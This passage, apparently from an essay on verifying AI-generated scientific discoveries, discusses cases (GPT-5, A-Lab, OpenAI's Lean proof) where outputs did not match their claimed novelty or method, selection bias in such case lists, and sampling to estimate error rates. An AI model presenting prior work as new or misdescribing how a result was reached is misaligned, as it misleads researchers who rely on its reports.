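The case shows that a model's disagreement with accepted data can be worth investigating even when the data seem more trustworthy, but not that the model is usually right when the two disagree. To find that out, Pios would need to investigate a random sample of the disagreements, including those where the model's prediction looked implausible.

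### What the cases have in common

In several of these cases, the AI produced something real that did not match its description. GPT-5 found genuine solutions that other people had written. A-Lab made real compounds that critics identified as already known. OpenAI's Lean code proves a theorem, but not by the argument in its manuscript. Someone who inspected only the output could have missed all three problems. People found them by comparing the output with the claim and with something the model had not produced, such as earlier papers or the rules for reading an X-ray pattern.

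Outsiders could make these comparisons because they had access to the evidence. Leeman and colleagues needed A-Lab's X-ray patterns, and Bastounis and colleagues needed both the manuscript and the Lean code. When a company withholds the written proof, the prompts or the model, outsiders can check only some of its claims.

These cases don't show how often AI discoveries are false or already known. Companies choose which successes to announce, and journalists choose which announcements and failures to cover. Critics also examine famous claims more closely than obscure ones, so they are more likely to find errors in them. The proportion of failures in a collection of cases could therefore be far higher or lower than the true rate. The audits of published papers come closer to measuring error rates, although they cover different kinds of error.

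The 722 manuscripts would allow a better estimate of the error rate. Specialists could check a random sample of those without Lean proofs and record every serious error, whether or not OpenAI could repair it. If they found none in 100 manuscripts, the true share with serious errors could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. To estimate how often the model succeeds, they would also need a full list of the problems it attempted, drawn up before anyone knew which ones it had solved.
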